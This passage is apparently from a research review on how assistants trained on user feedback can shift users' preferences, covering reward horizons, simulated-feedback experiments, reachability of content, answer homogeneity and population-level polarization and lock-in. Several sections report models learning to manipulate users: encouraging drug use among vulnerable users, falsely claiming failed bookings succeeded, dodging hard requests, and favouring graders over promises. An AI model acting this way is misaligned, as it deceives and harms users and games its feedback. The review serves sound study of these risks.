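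If users made easier requests, approval would rise even if the assistant did not change. Suppose it satisfies people on 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. A user who asks equal numbers of both is satisfied 77.5% of the time, and if only one request in five is hard, that rises to 88%. The Copilot logs provide weak evidence of such a shift. Individuals used the product for fewer kinds of task over time, but the logs do not show that the remaining requests were easier.

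Users can also lower their standards for things other than the assistant's replies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for fast food. If the company trains the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may score better than holding her to the plan. In that case, Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet and the assistant gets excellent ratings.

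Heavy users may also become harder to satisfy, because people get used to good replies. An assistant could still gain if the alternatives came to look worse. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic assistant did become less satisfied with the people around them.

If users came to want more validation over time, that would be a problem because assistants can so easily agree with them. People who tried three assistants once preferred the sycophantic one, but that experiment could not show whether the preference grows with use. In the simulated circle, users at 270° are worth more because they are predictable, and the closest match among assistant users is people with settled views. But people with firm opinions also give lower ratings to replies that contradict them, so they are easy to satisfy only if the assistant agrees. The three-week trial found no difference in certainty between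 users of the sycophantic and neutral assistants.

A person may change in any of these ways for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore define influence by comparing how the person changed with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. For an assistant, the nearest practical equivalent is to compare its users with a randomly chosen group that goes without it or uses one trained differently.

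### How far ahead the training looks

The usual theory of training assumes that a person judges outcomes by one fixed standard. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues instead use a model in which the standard can change, including through the system's actions. In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but the first showing turns him into a believer, and he scores each further showing at +100.

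Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Showing Bob the theories gives a total score of -100 over one step, 0 over two, and more than 0 over three or more. A system trained on the sum of scores will therefore turn Bob into a believer whenever training counts more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states and a one-way change between them. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal system makes the change once training counts enough steps.

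Developers have mostly trained assistants on one reply at a time, which removes the incentive to upset Ana today for the sake of better ratings next month. Some incentive to influence her remains, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed the standard they judge it by. If Bob gave his rating after the first showing had converted him, he would rate it +100 instead of −100, and influencing him would increase the reward even at a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues liken training on human ratings to this case. A reply can get a higher rating immediately by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

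Short horizons can even encourage some kinds of influence. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A myopic system ignores that loss of trust because it optimizes only for the click. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to account for such delayed effects.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to resent, but it would not discourage influence that they come to endorse. Bob the believer, for example, would report that he was very satisfied.

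The effective horizon can also be longer than the period the reward covers. For example, Meta's character team chose which version to release partly based on a week of engagement.

Changing the objective is hard to do well. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. Judging everything by the user's initial preferences can lock people in, even though it seems the safest option. If an assistant's training scored its replies to Ana by her initial reluctance to leave the law, it would reward the assistant for keeping her reluctant, even if she would have changed her mind for good reasons. The penalty in the circle simulation has a milder form of the same problem because it relies partly on users' starting tastes.

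### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best direct test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the latest version of the model talked with users played by other language models, which gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team trained it to produce more of what had earned approval.

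| Setting | What simulated users approved of | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | Claim that the booking had worked, ignore the failure or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The assistant in general, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
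| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting comes closest to what recommender models predict. The user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the assistant's first reply affects the choice. In the simulation the experience is pleasant, so users who go ahead are in a better mood when they rate the next reply. The assistant can therefore get a better rating by changing what the user does, with a horizon of only two turns. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes everybody who takes the risk enjoys it.

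Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users did so, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model still learned to encourage harm in conversations with the 2%, while behaving well with everyone else, because it could use background details about each user to tell the two groups apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would lose far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%.

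This result links the training incentive to personalisation. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant with memory has notes about the person who will judge it, and those notes could serve as the cue.

When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not expose the problem, because the trained model scored no worse on them than before training. Mixing in safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training examples. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

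The evidence is limited because the model was small, although the team found the same increase in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where the theory suggests more scope for influence. Training became unstable and the models were no more harmful than with one or two turns, so the simulations do not show whether a longer horizon makes a language model more manipulative.

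Reliance on simulated users is a further weakness. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to and became only slightly more sycophantic over a conversation. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first response, and the gap grew. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites similar warnings, including findings by Zhou and colleagues that simulated users are too cooperative and by Seshadri and colleagues that the choice of simulator affects how often an agent succeeds. Training against simulated users who are unusually easy to please probably exaggerates how quickly manipulation is rewarded.

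Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small share of real users to give feedback that rewards harm. The GPT-4o update and Meta's training on heart reactions partly support that reply, since feedback from real people appears to have distorted both assistants. But neither case shows an assistant learning to make its users easier to please.

### Models that work out what earns reward

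In the thumbs-up experiments, the model had to find each trick by chance before training could strengthen it. A model that reasons about how its replies will be scored might rely less on chance. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces such models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

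In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which finishing meant breaking an explicit promise. The more the copies' behavior differs, the more the model follows its grader. The opposite preferences matter because a model told only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too.

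The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one long training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on a set of 14 coding tests.

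All of this concerns coding, and none of it involves changing a person. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training and rely on simpler habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat. The result matters for drift because a company that trains on users' reactions makes the user the grader. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could then do the same with Ana, including by attending to her moods and blind spots.

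Researchers could adapt this method for conversation by teaching one copy of an assistant that the rating system rewards reassurance while users want correction, and teaching another copy the opposite. If each copy gave the kind of reply it was taught the rating system rewards, the assistant would be optimizing for its score rather than for what users want.

### Three ways to raise approval

An assistant's approval rate can rise in at least three ways without its answers getting better. The assistant can change the preferences of its existing users, attract more users who are easy to satisfy, or avoid requests it is likely to fail. Only the first involves changing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Krueger and colleagues with distinguishing the first two.

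Suppose 100 users rate an assistant equally often. Sixty are easy to please and approve of 90% of its replies, and 40 are demanding and approve of 40%, so the overall approval rate is 70%. The rate rises to 80% if 20 of the demanding users become easy to please. It also rises to 80% if 25 of the demanding users give up and leave, although nobody who remains has changed. And it rises to 80% if the assistant steers the demanding users away from the requests it tends to fail, so that their approval rises to 65%.

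Selection of this kind may already be happening. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, with one copy getting 90% of its feedback from Democrats and the other 90% from Republicans. On new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. On average, each copy moved toward its audience, whose simulated opinions came from surveys and stayed the same. A company whose approval rose this way could wrongly conclude that its assistant was persuading people.

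Selection can also distort records of change over time, and may explain part of the upward trend that Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's feedback data.

In both simulated and real training, assistants avoided tasks they might fail. The booking assistant discouraged travel when its tool failed, and Cursor's coding model asked questions to put off risky edits. Neither behavior depended on a change in the user's preferences. Nie and colleagues also found that some activities with Meta's characters earn a thumbs-up more often than others, so a chatbot trained directly on those clicks could get more of them by steering the conversation from one activity to another.

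A company could tell the three explanations apart by giving the old version of the assistant back to a random sample of its current users. In the example, if 20 people have become easier to please, the old version will now score 80% instead of 70%. If 25 people have left, it will also score 80%, but each remaining person will rate it as they did before. If the new version has been dodging hard requests, the old one will score 70% again, because it attempts those requests and fails.

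The test works less well once an assistant has been dodging questions for a long time. If Ana's assistant deflects every question about pensions, she may stop asking them. The old version will then score better with her too, because the dodging has changed what she asks.

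## What users can still reach when content is generated

If Ana stops asking about pensions, she misses answers that the assistant could have given. Recommender researchers study this kind of loss in terms of reachability. Dean and colleagues test whether a user can reach an item by looking for the smallest change the user could make, such as to old ratings or to reactions to newly recommended films, that would bring the item into the user's recommendations. If no such change exists, the user cannot reach the item.

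### Why nobody gets the mild thriller

When a system shows only the top-ranked film, which films a viewer can reach depends on geometry. We can plot each film the viewer has not seen as a point, with its numbers as coordinates, and stretch a rubber band around the points. Dean and colleagues prove that a film can rank first for some preference vector only if it sits at a corner of the band. With more than two numbers per film, the same condition applies to the corners of a many-sided solid called the convex hull.

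The mild thriller in Ana's catalogue lies inside the band. Its numbers, (0.3, 0.2), are a weighted average of the numbers for three other films: 55% war drama, 15% courtroom drama and 30% gentle romance. Anyone's affinity for the thriller is therefore the same weighted average of their affinities for those films. For Ana it is 0.55 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.30 × (−0.96) = 0.36. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so every possible viewer likes at least one of the three films as much as the thriller or more.

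The thriller becomes reachable once a viewer has seen the courtroom drama, because it is then a corner of the set of unseen films. A viewer at (1.0, −0.7), who likes seriousness and dislikes action, has an affinity of 0.16 for the thriller and 0.04 for the war drama.

Dean and colleagues tested a catalogue of 10,681 films using 10 million MovieLens ratings. With 16 numbers per film, about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The test misses some reachable films because it tries only one user vector per film, a copy of the film's own vector. For example, the thriller would fail even for viewers who have seen the courtroom drama, because a viewer at (0.3, 0.2) still prefers the war drama.

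Films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than films that passed. A film that is never recommended collects few new ratings, which may keep it out of reach when the company refits the model. Users could reach slightly more of the catalogue after rating five random new films than after rating the five new films that the system expected them to like most.

### Reachability as a probability

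When a policy chooses at random, every film has some chance of appearing. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore ask how high a user could push that chance. In their main policy, a film's chance is proportional to e raised to a constant times the user's affinity for the film. No preference vector gives the thriller more than about a 21% chance, barely above the 20% from picking one of the five films at random, but a user can push the war drama's chance as close to 100% as they like.

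An audit covered two kinds of recommender on a million film ratings. One used preference vectors, and the other predicted a user's rating of a film from their ratings of similar films. In both, films with higher average ratings were more likely to appear, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.95. In calculations of the best chance users could give each film by rating ten more films, the correlation fell to 0.57 in the vector system but stayed at 0.94 in the other, so users of the second system could do almost nothing to remove the advantage of well-rated films.

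A company can make unreachable films reachable without making its predictions worse. Curmei and colleagues add one number to each film's vector, chosen so that all the vectors have the same length, and give every user a 0 in that position. Every prediction stays the same, but the films now lie on the surface of a sphere, where every point is a corner. The thriller's extra number is 0.93, and to reach the thriller, a user has to rate other films whose extra number is also non-zero. Ana's five-film catalogue has no other films like that, but a large catalogue would have many.

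These calculations give an upper limit on what users can reach, because they assume that people know how the model works and rate films strategically. A film can therefore count as reachable and still never be recommended to anyone.

### When the user can ask

The proof about the thriller depends on a fixed set of films competing for one slot and a viewer who can influence the choice only through ratings. None of these conditions holds for an assistant. Ana can ask for a mildly serious thriller with a little action, and the assistant can write one without ranking it against a war drama. In principle, she can get almost anything except what the model refuses to write or lacks the knowledge to write.

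A model may be able to write something that users cannot get it to write. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortfall between what a user wants and what she gets into two gaps. If Ana would score the best conceivable resignation letter at 10, the best letter the model could ever write at 9, and the one she gets at 6, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 3. A refusal or missing knowledge widens the producibility gap, and a request that fails to convey what she wants widens the steerability gap.

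To isolate the second gap, they had a model rewrite a news headline in some style, then gave people five attempts to make the same model produce that exact rewrite. People could not use words from the target, which kept them from simply telling the model to repeat it. Other people rated the results and were very satisfied only 17% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, which is what chance would predict. All five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow such requests better. Real users also rarely need one exact wording.

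Vafa and colleagues found that people using image models did better when they chose from variations the system offered than when they rewrote their prompts. The last image was closer to the target than the first 74% of the time with variations and 55% of the time with rewriting. Some goals are evidently easier to recognise than to describe, and a menu like the one a recommender provides helps people reach them.

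In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback lets a user steer a model to a requested value. They asked three small open models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, then told each model after every attempt whether it had been too formal or too casual. Without examples, none of the three could produce the full range within five turns, whatever the conversation had started with. With five examples in the first request, two of them could, but they often overshot after feedback. Larger versions of one model did better, though even the version with 14 billion parameters missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values. The largest commercial models are probably easier to steer, but the test shows that a model may not produce what a user asks for.

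### How alike the answers are

Most people take the first answer they get, so what the assistant writes by default matters even if they could have asked for something else. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

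Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its similarity figures with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, the similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same request.

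| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model, in *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by their embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Pairs of answers from one model still pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after the correction. The figures in the first row come from a setting meant to make answers more varied, and those for the ordinary setting are at least as high.

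Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Many of the rare images came from answers that listed several metaphors, which only five of the models tended to give. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85% used the river. A user who drew five of these single-metaphor answers at random would have a 55% chance of seeing at least one that didn't use the river.

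Of the 12 subjects they tried, time was also among those with the least varied responses. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Nobody knows whether the models are less varied than people, because neither team has human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample from paid participants but discarded it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers.

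Asking for an original metaphor, or telling the model to avoid whatever most models would write, made the embeddings more varied. Among the answers that the labeller could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. A user who asks for something unusual is less likely to get the standard answer, but may not have many more ideas to choose from.

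### Prompts, profiles and notes

Prompts can greatly change a model's answers to political and moral questions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared models' answers after prompts favouring government authority and prompts favouring individual rights. In English, their support for restricting rights differed by 3.10 points on average, on a measure where 0 means no effect and values near 4 mean a very large one. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest support for restrictions by default but shifted the most when prompted, so a model's default view is a poor guide to what it will say on request.

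Without such a prompt, some views hardly appear. *POW* (2025) gave models tasks that reveal a political stance indirectly and found that most rarely expressed authoritarian left-wing or economically right-wing liberal positions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes a similar limit to training, which makes models fluent as a polite, educated assistant but poor at being anything else. When a user asks for a character that conflicts with this default, the model often keeps to the default.

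These results matter most to people who do not know what to ask for, because they depend on the assistant to mention views they have not heard of. Most assistants will explain a view if the user names it. People also tend to ask questions that suit what they already think. *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how an assistant's memory affects the variety of its answers, cites human studies in which people who searched by talking with a model saw more one-sided information, especially when the model reinforced their views.

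Memory can narrow answers further. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the share of useful options for a question that appeared in the answer. Adding a user profile or notes retrieved from memory lowered that share in every model tested. The missing options differed between groups of users, sometimes along the lines of social stereotypes. Some omissions may be sensible, since a person with no savings gains little from a list of expensive courses, but users can't judge whether an omission is sensible if they don't know about it.

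A stored note about a user's preferences can also override a request, even when the note is accurate. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes someone who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The software retrieves a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm, because that preference also concerns audio, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. *MemBubble* notes that earlier tests of lost variety mostly used invented user histories and often placed preferences directly in the model's input, while a real product has to search a large store of notes.

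### How far away is a viewpoint?

Users can nearly always reach a given viewpoint through an assistant, so it is more informative to measure how likely the viewpoint is to appear after an ordinary request and how many turns it takes. Suppose Ana's best option is to keep practising law and teach it part-time at a college, which she has not considered. Researchers could send the assistant three versions of her question many times, with and without a stored note that she plans to become a teacher. The percentages below are invented.

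| Ana's request | Chance that the answer mentions part-time teaching, no memory | The same, with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Should I retrain as a teacher? | 4% | 1% |
| What options am I missing? | 30% | 15% |
| Could I teach law part-time? | 100% | 100% |

The option is reachable in every cell by the recommender definition. But with the first request, Ana would need 25 fresh conversations on average before it came up, or 100 if the assistant had the note. With the second request, she would need about three, or seven with the note. If the last row were close to zero, the cause would be a refusal or a gap in the model's knowledge.

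Curmei and colleagues use a related measure called lift, the best chance a user could achieve divided by the chance without any effort. Here it is 100 ÷ 4 = 25. They treat high lift as a sign that users have influence, but note that an extremely high lift can simply mean the starting chance was tiny. The lift of 25 is little use to Ana because she does not know which question would produce it.

The number of test conversations needed can be modest, and Cheng and colleagues prove a formula for it. To catch, with confidence 1 − δ, every one of N viewpoints that has at least a chance p of appearing, a tester needs ln(δ/N) ÷ ln(1 − p) conversations, and never fewer than N. For ten viewpoints, a 5% chance and 95% confidence, that is 104 conversations. A viewpoint that never appears in them is very probably one that fewer than one user in twenty would see. The guarantee holds only for the kind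 of request tested, so the requests should come from ordinary people who have not thought of the viewpoint. *STEER-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether models can adopt a community's views, first gives the model sample answers from that community, which few users would do.

Turns within one conversation need a separate count because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Its answer to Ana's fifth question in a chat about teacher training is therefore not an independent sample. A tester would have to run the whole conversation and record when the option first comes up.

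*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two scores. Coverage is the share of the viewpoints people hold that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that people hold. If people hold eight views and an answer gives four, three of which are among the eight, coverage is 3/8 and validity is 3/4. An assistant could raise coverage by listing every view it can think of, but its validity would then fall. Both scores depend on who draws up the list of views that count.

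### Pleasing people without moving them

A wide choice of content also gives a system more ways to satisfy people without changing their tastes. Dean and Morgenstern study a recommender that tries to keep each user's preference vector where it started. Showing Ana only the war drama fails because biased assimilation moves her tastes to the film's vector, whose inner product with her old tastes is 0.96. The shortfall of 0.04 then recurs every round, so the total shortfall grows in proportion to time.

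A random mixture can do better. Ana's vector equals 0.75 times the war drama plus 0.35 times the courtroom drama. Dividing each amount by her affinity for the film gives 0.78 and 0.44, so the service should show war dramas 64% of the time and courtroom dramas 36% of the time. The average push on her tastes is then the step size multiplied by

0.64 × 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.36 × 0.80 × (1, 0) = (0.66, 0.49)

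This points in the same direction as her own vector, so her tastes do not change on average after rescaling. Her average affinity for what she sees is 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the best single film at the start.

Each film still shifts her tastes a little to one side. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the step size shrinks over time and some further conditions hold, these shifts very probably fade and her tastes settle where they began. The total shortfall then grows only logarithmically with time. With a fixed step size, her tastes keep fluctuating around the starting point.

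The mixture exists only if the catalogue meets two conditions. First, the user's vector must be a sum of positive amounts of the items, where an item the user dislikes counts as its opposite because it has the same effect under this rule. Second, the items must lie close enough to the user that no other direction gets a stronger push than the user's own. For a user at (1, 0) and two films at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), an equal mixture balances exactly, but the pull along the second quality is three times as strong as the pull along the first, so any small drift to one side grows. When two films sit evenly on either side of a user, the balance is stable only if the user's affinity for each is above 0.71.

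With 50 qualities instead of two, a typical user needs about 50 suitable items nearby, and a real catalogue may not have them for someone with unusual tastes. An assistant can avoid this problem by writing an item that matches the user exactly. An item whose vector equals the user's pushes along the user's existing tastes and leaves them unchanged, so that one item replaces the whole mixture.

The assistant's replies still have to match Ana's taste on average. If they scatter evenly and not too widely around it, the errors cancel, as they do in the mixture. If the assistant's habits always push the replies to the same side, the effect is the same as showing her the war drama every time. Models give similar answers, which is a reason to expect this second kind of error, at least in style and choice of ideas.

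An assistant would also need to know Ana's initial tastes, and assistants often act on preferences that users have outgrown. Dean and Morgenstern show that a system can in principle work out someone's initial vector from their reactions, provided the items shown cover all the qualities. With 50 qualities, that takes at least 50 varied items, and each one changes the user's tastes. The calculation corrects for these changes by working backwards through the update rule, so it needs the step size, which is unknown for an assistant's replies.

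## Do many users of one assistant drift apart or grow alike?

An assistant that shifts each user's preferences only slightly can still change how much people differ from one another, because millions of people use it. Recommender models with biased assimilation predict that people will drift apart even if they all see the same content, while models of a shared assistant mostly predict that they will grow alike.

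### How identical content can split a crowd

In *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, everyone sees the same sequence of randomly chosen messages and updates by biased assimilation. The paper compares two people by the angle between their preference vectors, where 0° means identical preferences and 180° means opposite ones. It proves that the average change in this angle is zero and that the angle can settle only at 0° or 180°. The chance that two people end up as opposites is therefore their starting angle divided by 180°. For example, people who start 60° apart become opposites one time in three and otherwise come to agree completely. If starting preferences are spread evenly in all directions, the population splits into two opposed camps of about equal size.

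The prediction that users drift apart depends on the assumption that disliked content pushes people away. With a step size of 0.1, two users who start with affinities of +0.30 and −0.30 for an item are 1.96 apart after 30 viewings under biased assimilation, but only 0.03 apart under mere exposure, which has no repulsion. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) finds that homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, does not drive opinions further apart unless people also process information in a biased way.

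Even with repulsion, a population may not split. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, study a model in which people influence one another directly on any number of topics. Almost every starting population ends up either in two opposed camps or in full agreement, and people who start with similar enough opinions end up agreeing.

Most experiments with assistants, including *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), have found no repulsion. In that study, people who had first talked with a chatbot that opposed their view were more likely to shift their stance in a later discussion with another person. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, offers some weak evidence of repulsion. Moderates seemed the easiest to convince,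 while people with extreme views sometimes dug in when the chatbot disagreed. The paper calls this finding, which is based on reading the conversations, exploratory. Tone may matter as well. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) suggests that its chatbots were so respectful that some participants did not notice the disagreement.

### One set of default answers

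If people's preferences never move away from the content they see, a shared source of content makes those preferences more alike. An assistant is such a source because it has default answers and a default style. Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this for writing style. Each writer has a preferred style and settles at a mixture of that style and the assistant's. Suppose one writer naturally puts a personal story in 10% of paragraphs, another does so in 50%, and the assistant does so in 20%. If both writers give the assistant's style a weight of 0.75, they settle at 17.5% and 27.5%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10 but does not close, because each writer still gives some weight to their own preferred style.

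Retraining the assistant on the two writers' text changes the rates they settle at but not the gap between them. The assistant's rate moves to 30%, the average of the writers' preferences, and the writers settle at 25% and 35%. Personalised assistants can preserve more variety because each one also moves toward its own user.

The model also explains why people might accept more sameness than they would like. Each writer gains from clear, conventional prose, but readers and other writers get part of the benefit of a distinctive voice, so each writer has too little reason to keep one.

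An assistant's defaults can also influence the opinions of people who never ask for its view. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The edits still leaned in consistent directions, such as toward gun control and against atheism, and these were largely similar across families.

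In one mathematical model, people read posts that an AI has edited and form opinions partly from what they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way toward 0.8, so the first edit moves a post by 0.03. If people give 20% of the weight to their original view and 80% to the posts, opinions settle at about 0.59. The total shift is nearly three times that of the first edit because people write their shifted views into new posts, which the AI shifts again.

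### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that if an assistant also learns from its users, the feedback loop could lock a whole population into a false belief. They define lock-in as a belief becoming so dominant that opposing evidence can hardly dislodge it.

The formal model has one AI and many people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes a noisy measurement of the number and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI forms that estimate by combining everyone's beliefs. The trust level λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and the trust level λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's estimate.

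The error comes from double counting. When Ana hears the AI's estimate, she treats it as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the AI earlier. She adds it to her belief, the AI learns her more confident belief, and her original measurement comes back to her again. Whether this matters depends on the number of people multiplied by both trust levels, λ₁ and λ₂. If the product is 0.9, each echo of a measurement counts 10% less than the one before, so the echoes die out and everyone converges on the truth. If it is 1.1, each echo counts 10% more, so early measurements outweigh everything people learn later and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both trust levels are above 0.1.

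Lock-in in the model therefore requires both a feedback loop and too much trust. The threshold for lock-in falls as the number of people grows, but Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that lock-in is almost unavoidable for a product with millions of users, because trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI's total trust in its users stays fixed as their number grows, the condition for lock-in does not depend on that number. The model includes nothing else that would counteract the loop, such as people checking facts or an AI with its own sources of knowledge.

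In one set of simulations, 100 agents played by the small language model GPT-4.1 Nano each held a view on a topic from the forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round, they consulted an authority, played by the same model, which could see all their views. One topic was whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions on it began in two clusters on either side of the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended close together at about 0.9. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, so their opinions became both more alike and more extreme. Because the agents were all copies of one model, they probably converged more easily than 100 different people would.

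### What happened when new versions arrived

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, using a year of conversations from about 167,000 people. A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts, which software arranged in a tree from general subjects down to specific ideas. The diversity score is 1 when the concepts people raise are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

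| Test | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year in conversations with GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year in conversations with GPT-3.5 | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend when a new version replaced an old one (three cases) | Turned downward each time |
| Change within the same heavy users after updates | Fell, but narrowly missed significance |

The evidence partly supports the hypothesis. Most measures of diversity turned downward at the first update to GPT-3.5 and at the update to GPT-4. At the last update to GPT-3.5, only two of six measures fell significantly. Among heavy users, all six fell, but only two significantly. The opposite trends for the two models are hard to explain if talking to chatbots makes people's ideas converge in general.

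Comparing trends just before and just after an update helps to rule out slow changes in the world, but an update changes many things at once. A new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, so people may bring it different questions. They may also learn over time what a chatbot is good for, or different people may arrive, as in the Copilot logs. The GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. No test isolated the step the hypothesis depends on, in which the new version learns from its users' beliefs and repeats them.

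The score also measures which topics people raise with a chatbot, and these may not reflect what they believe. If someone stops asking about abortion, the diversity of topics falls even if their views haven't changed. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose a randomised trial, for instance with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies.

### Agreement against defaults

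An assistant sometimes gives its default answer, which makes users more alike, and sometimes agrees with them, which may make them drift apart. A small model, invented here for illustration and not taken from any of the studies, can show which effect is stronger.

Let x be a user's view on one question, where 0 is neutral, positive values are in favour and negative values are against. The assistant's default view is m. A share s of its influence consists of agreement, and the rest consists of its default answer. Agreement pushes the user further in the direction they already lean, with strength a. Each exchange changes the view by

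η × [(1 − s) × (m − x) + s × a × x]

where η is the step size. The default m affects every user equally, so it cancels out when we compare two users. Each exchange multiplies the gap between them by 1 + η × (s × a − (1 − s)). The gap shrinks if s is less than 1/(1 + a) and grows if s is more than that.

The table shows three users over 100 exchanges. It uses η = 0.05 and a = 0.5, which put the threshold at two thirds, and a default slightly in favour, m = 0.2.

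| Share of agreement | User who starts at −0.5 | User who starts at −0.1 | User who starts at +0.5 | Gap between first and last multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
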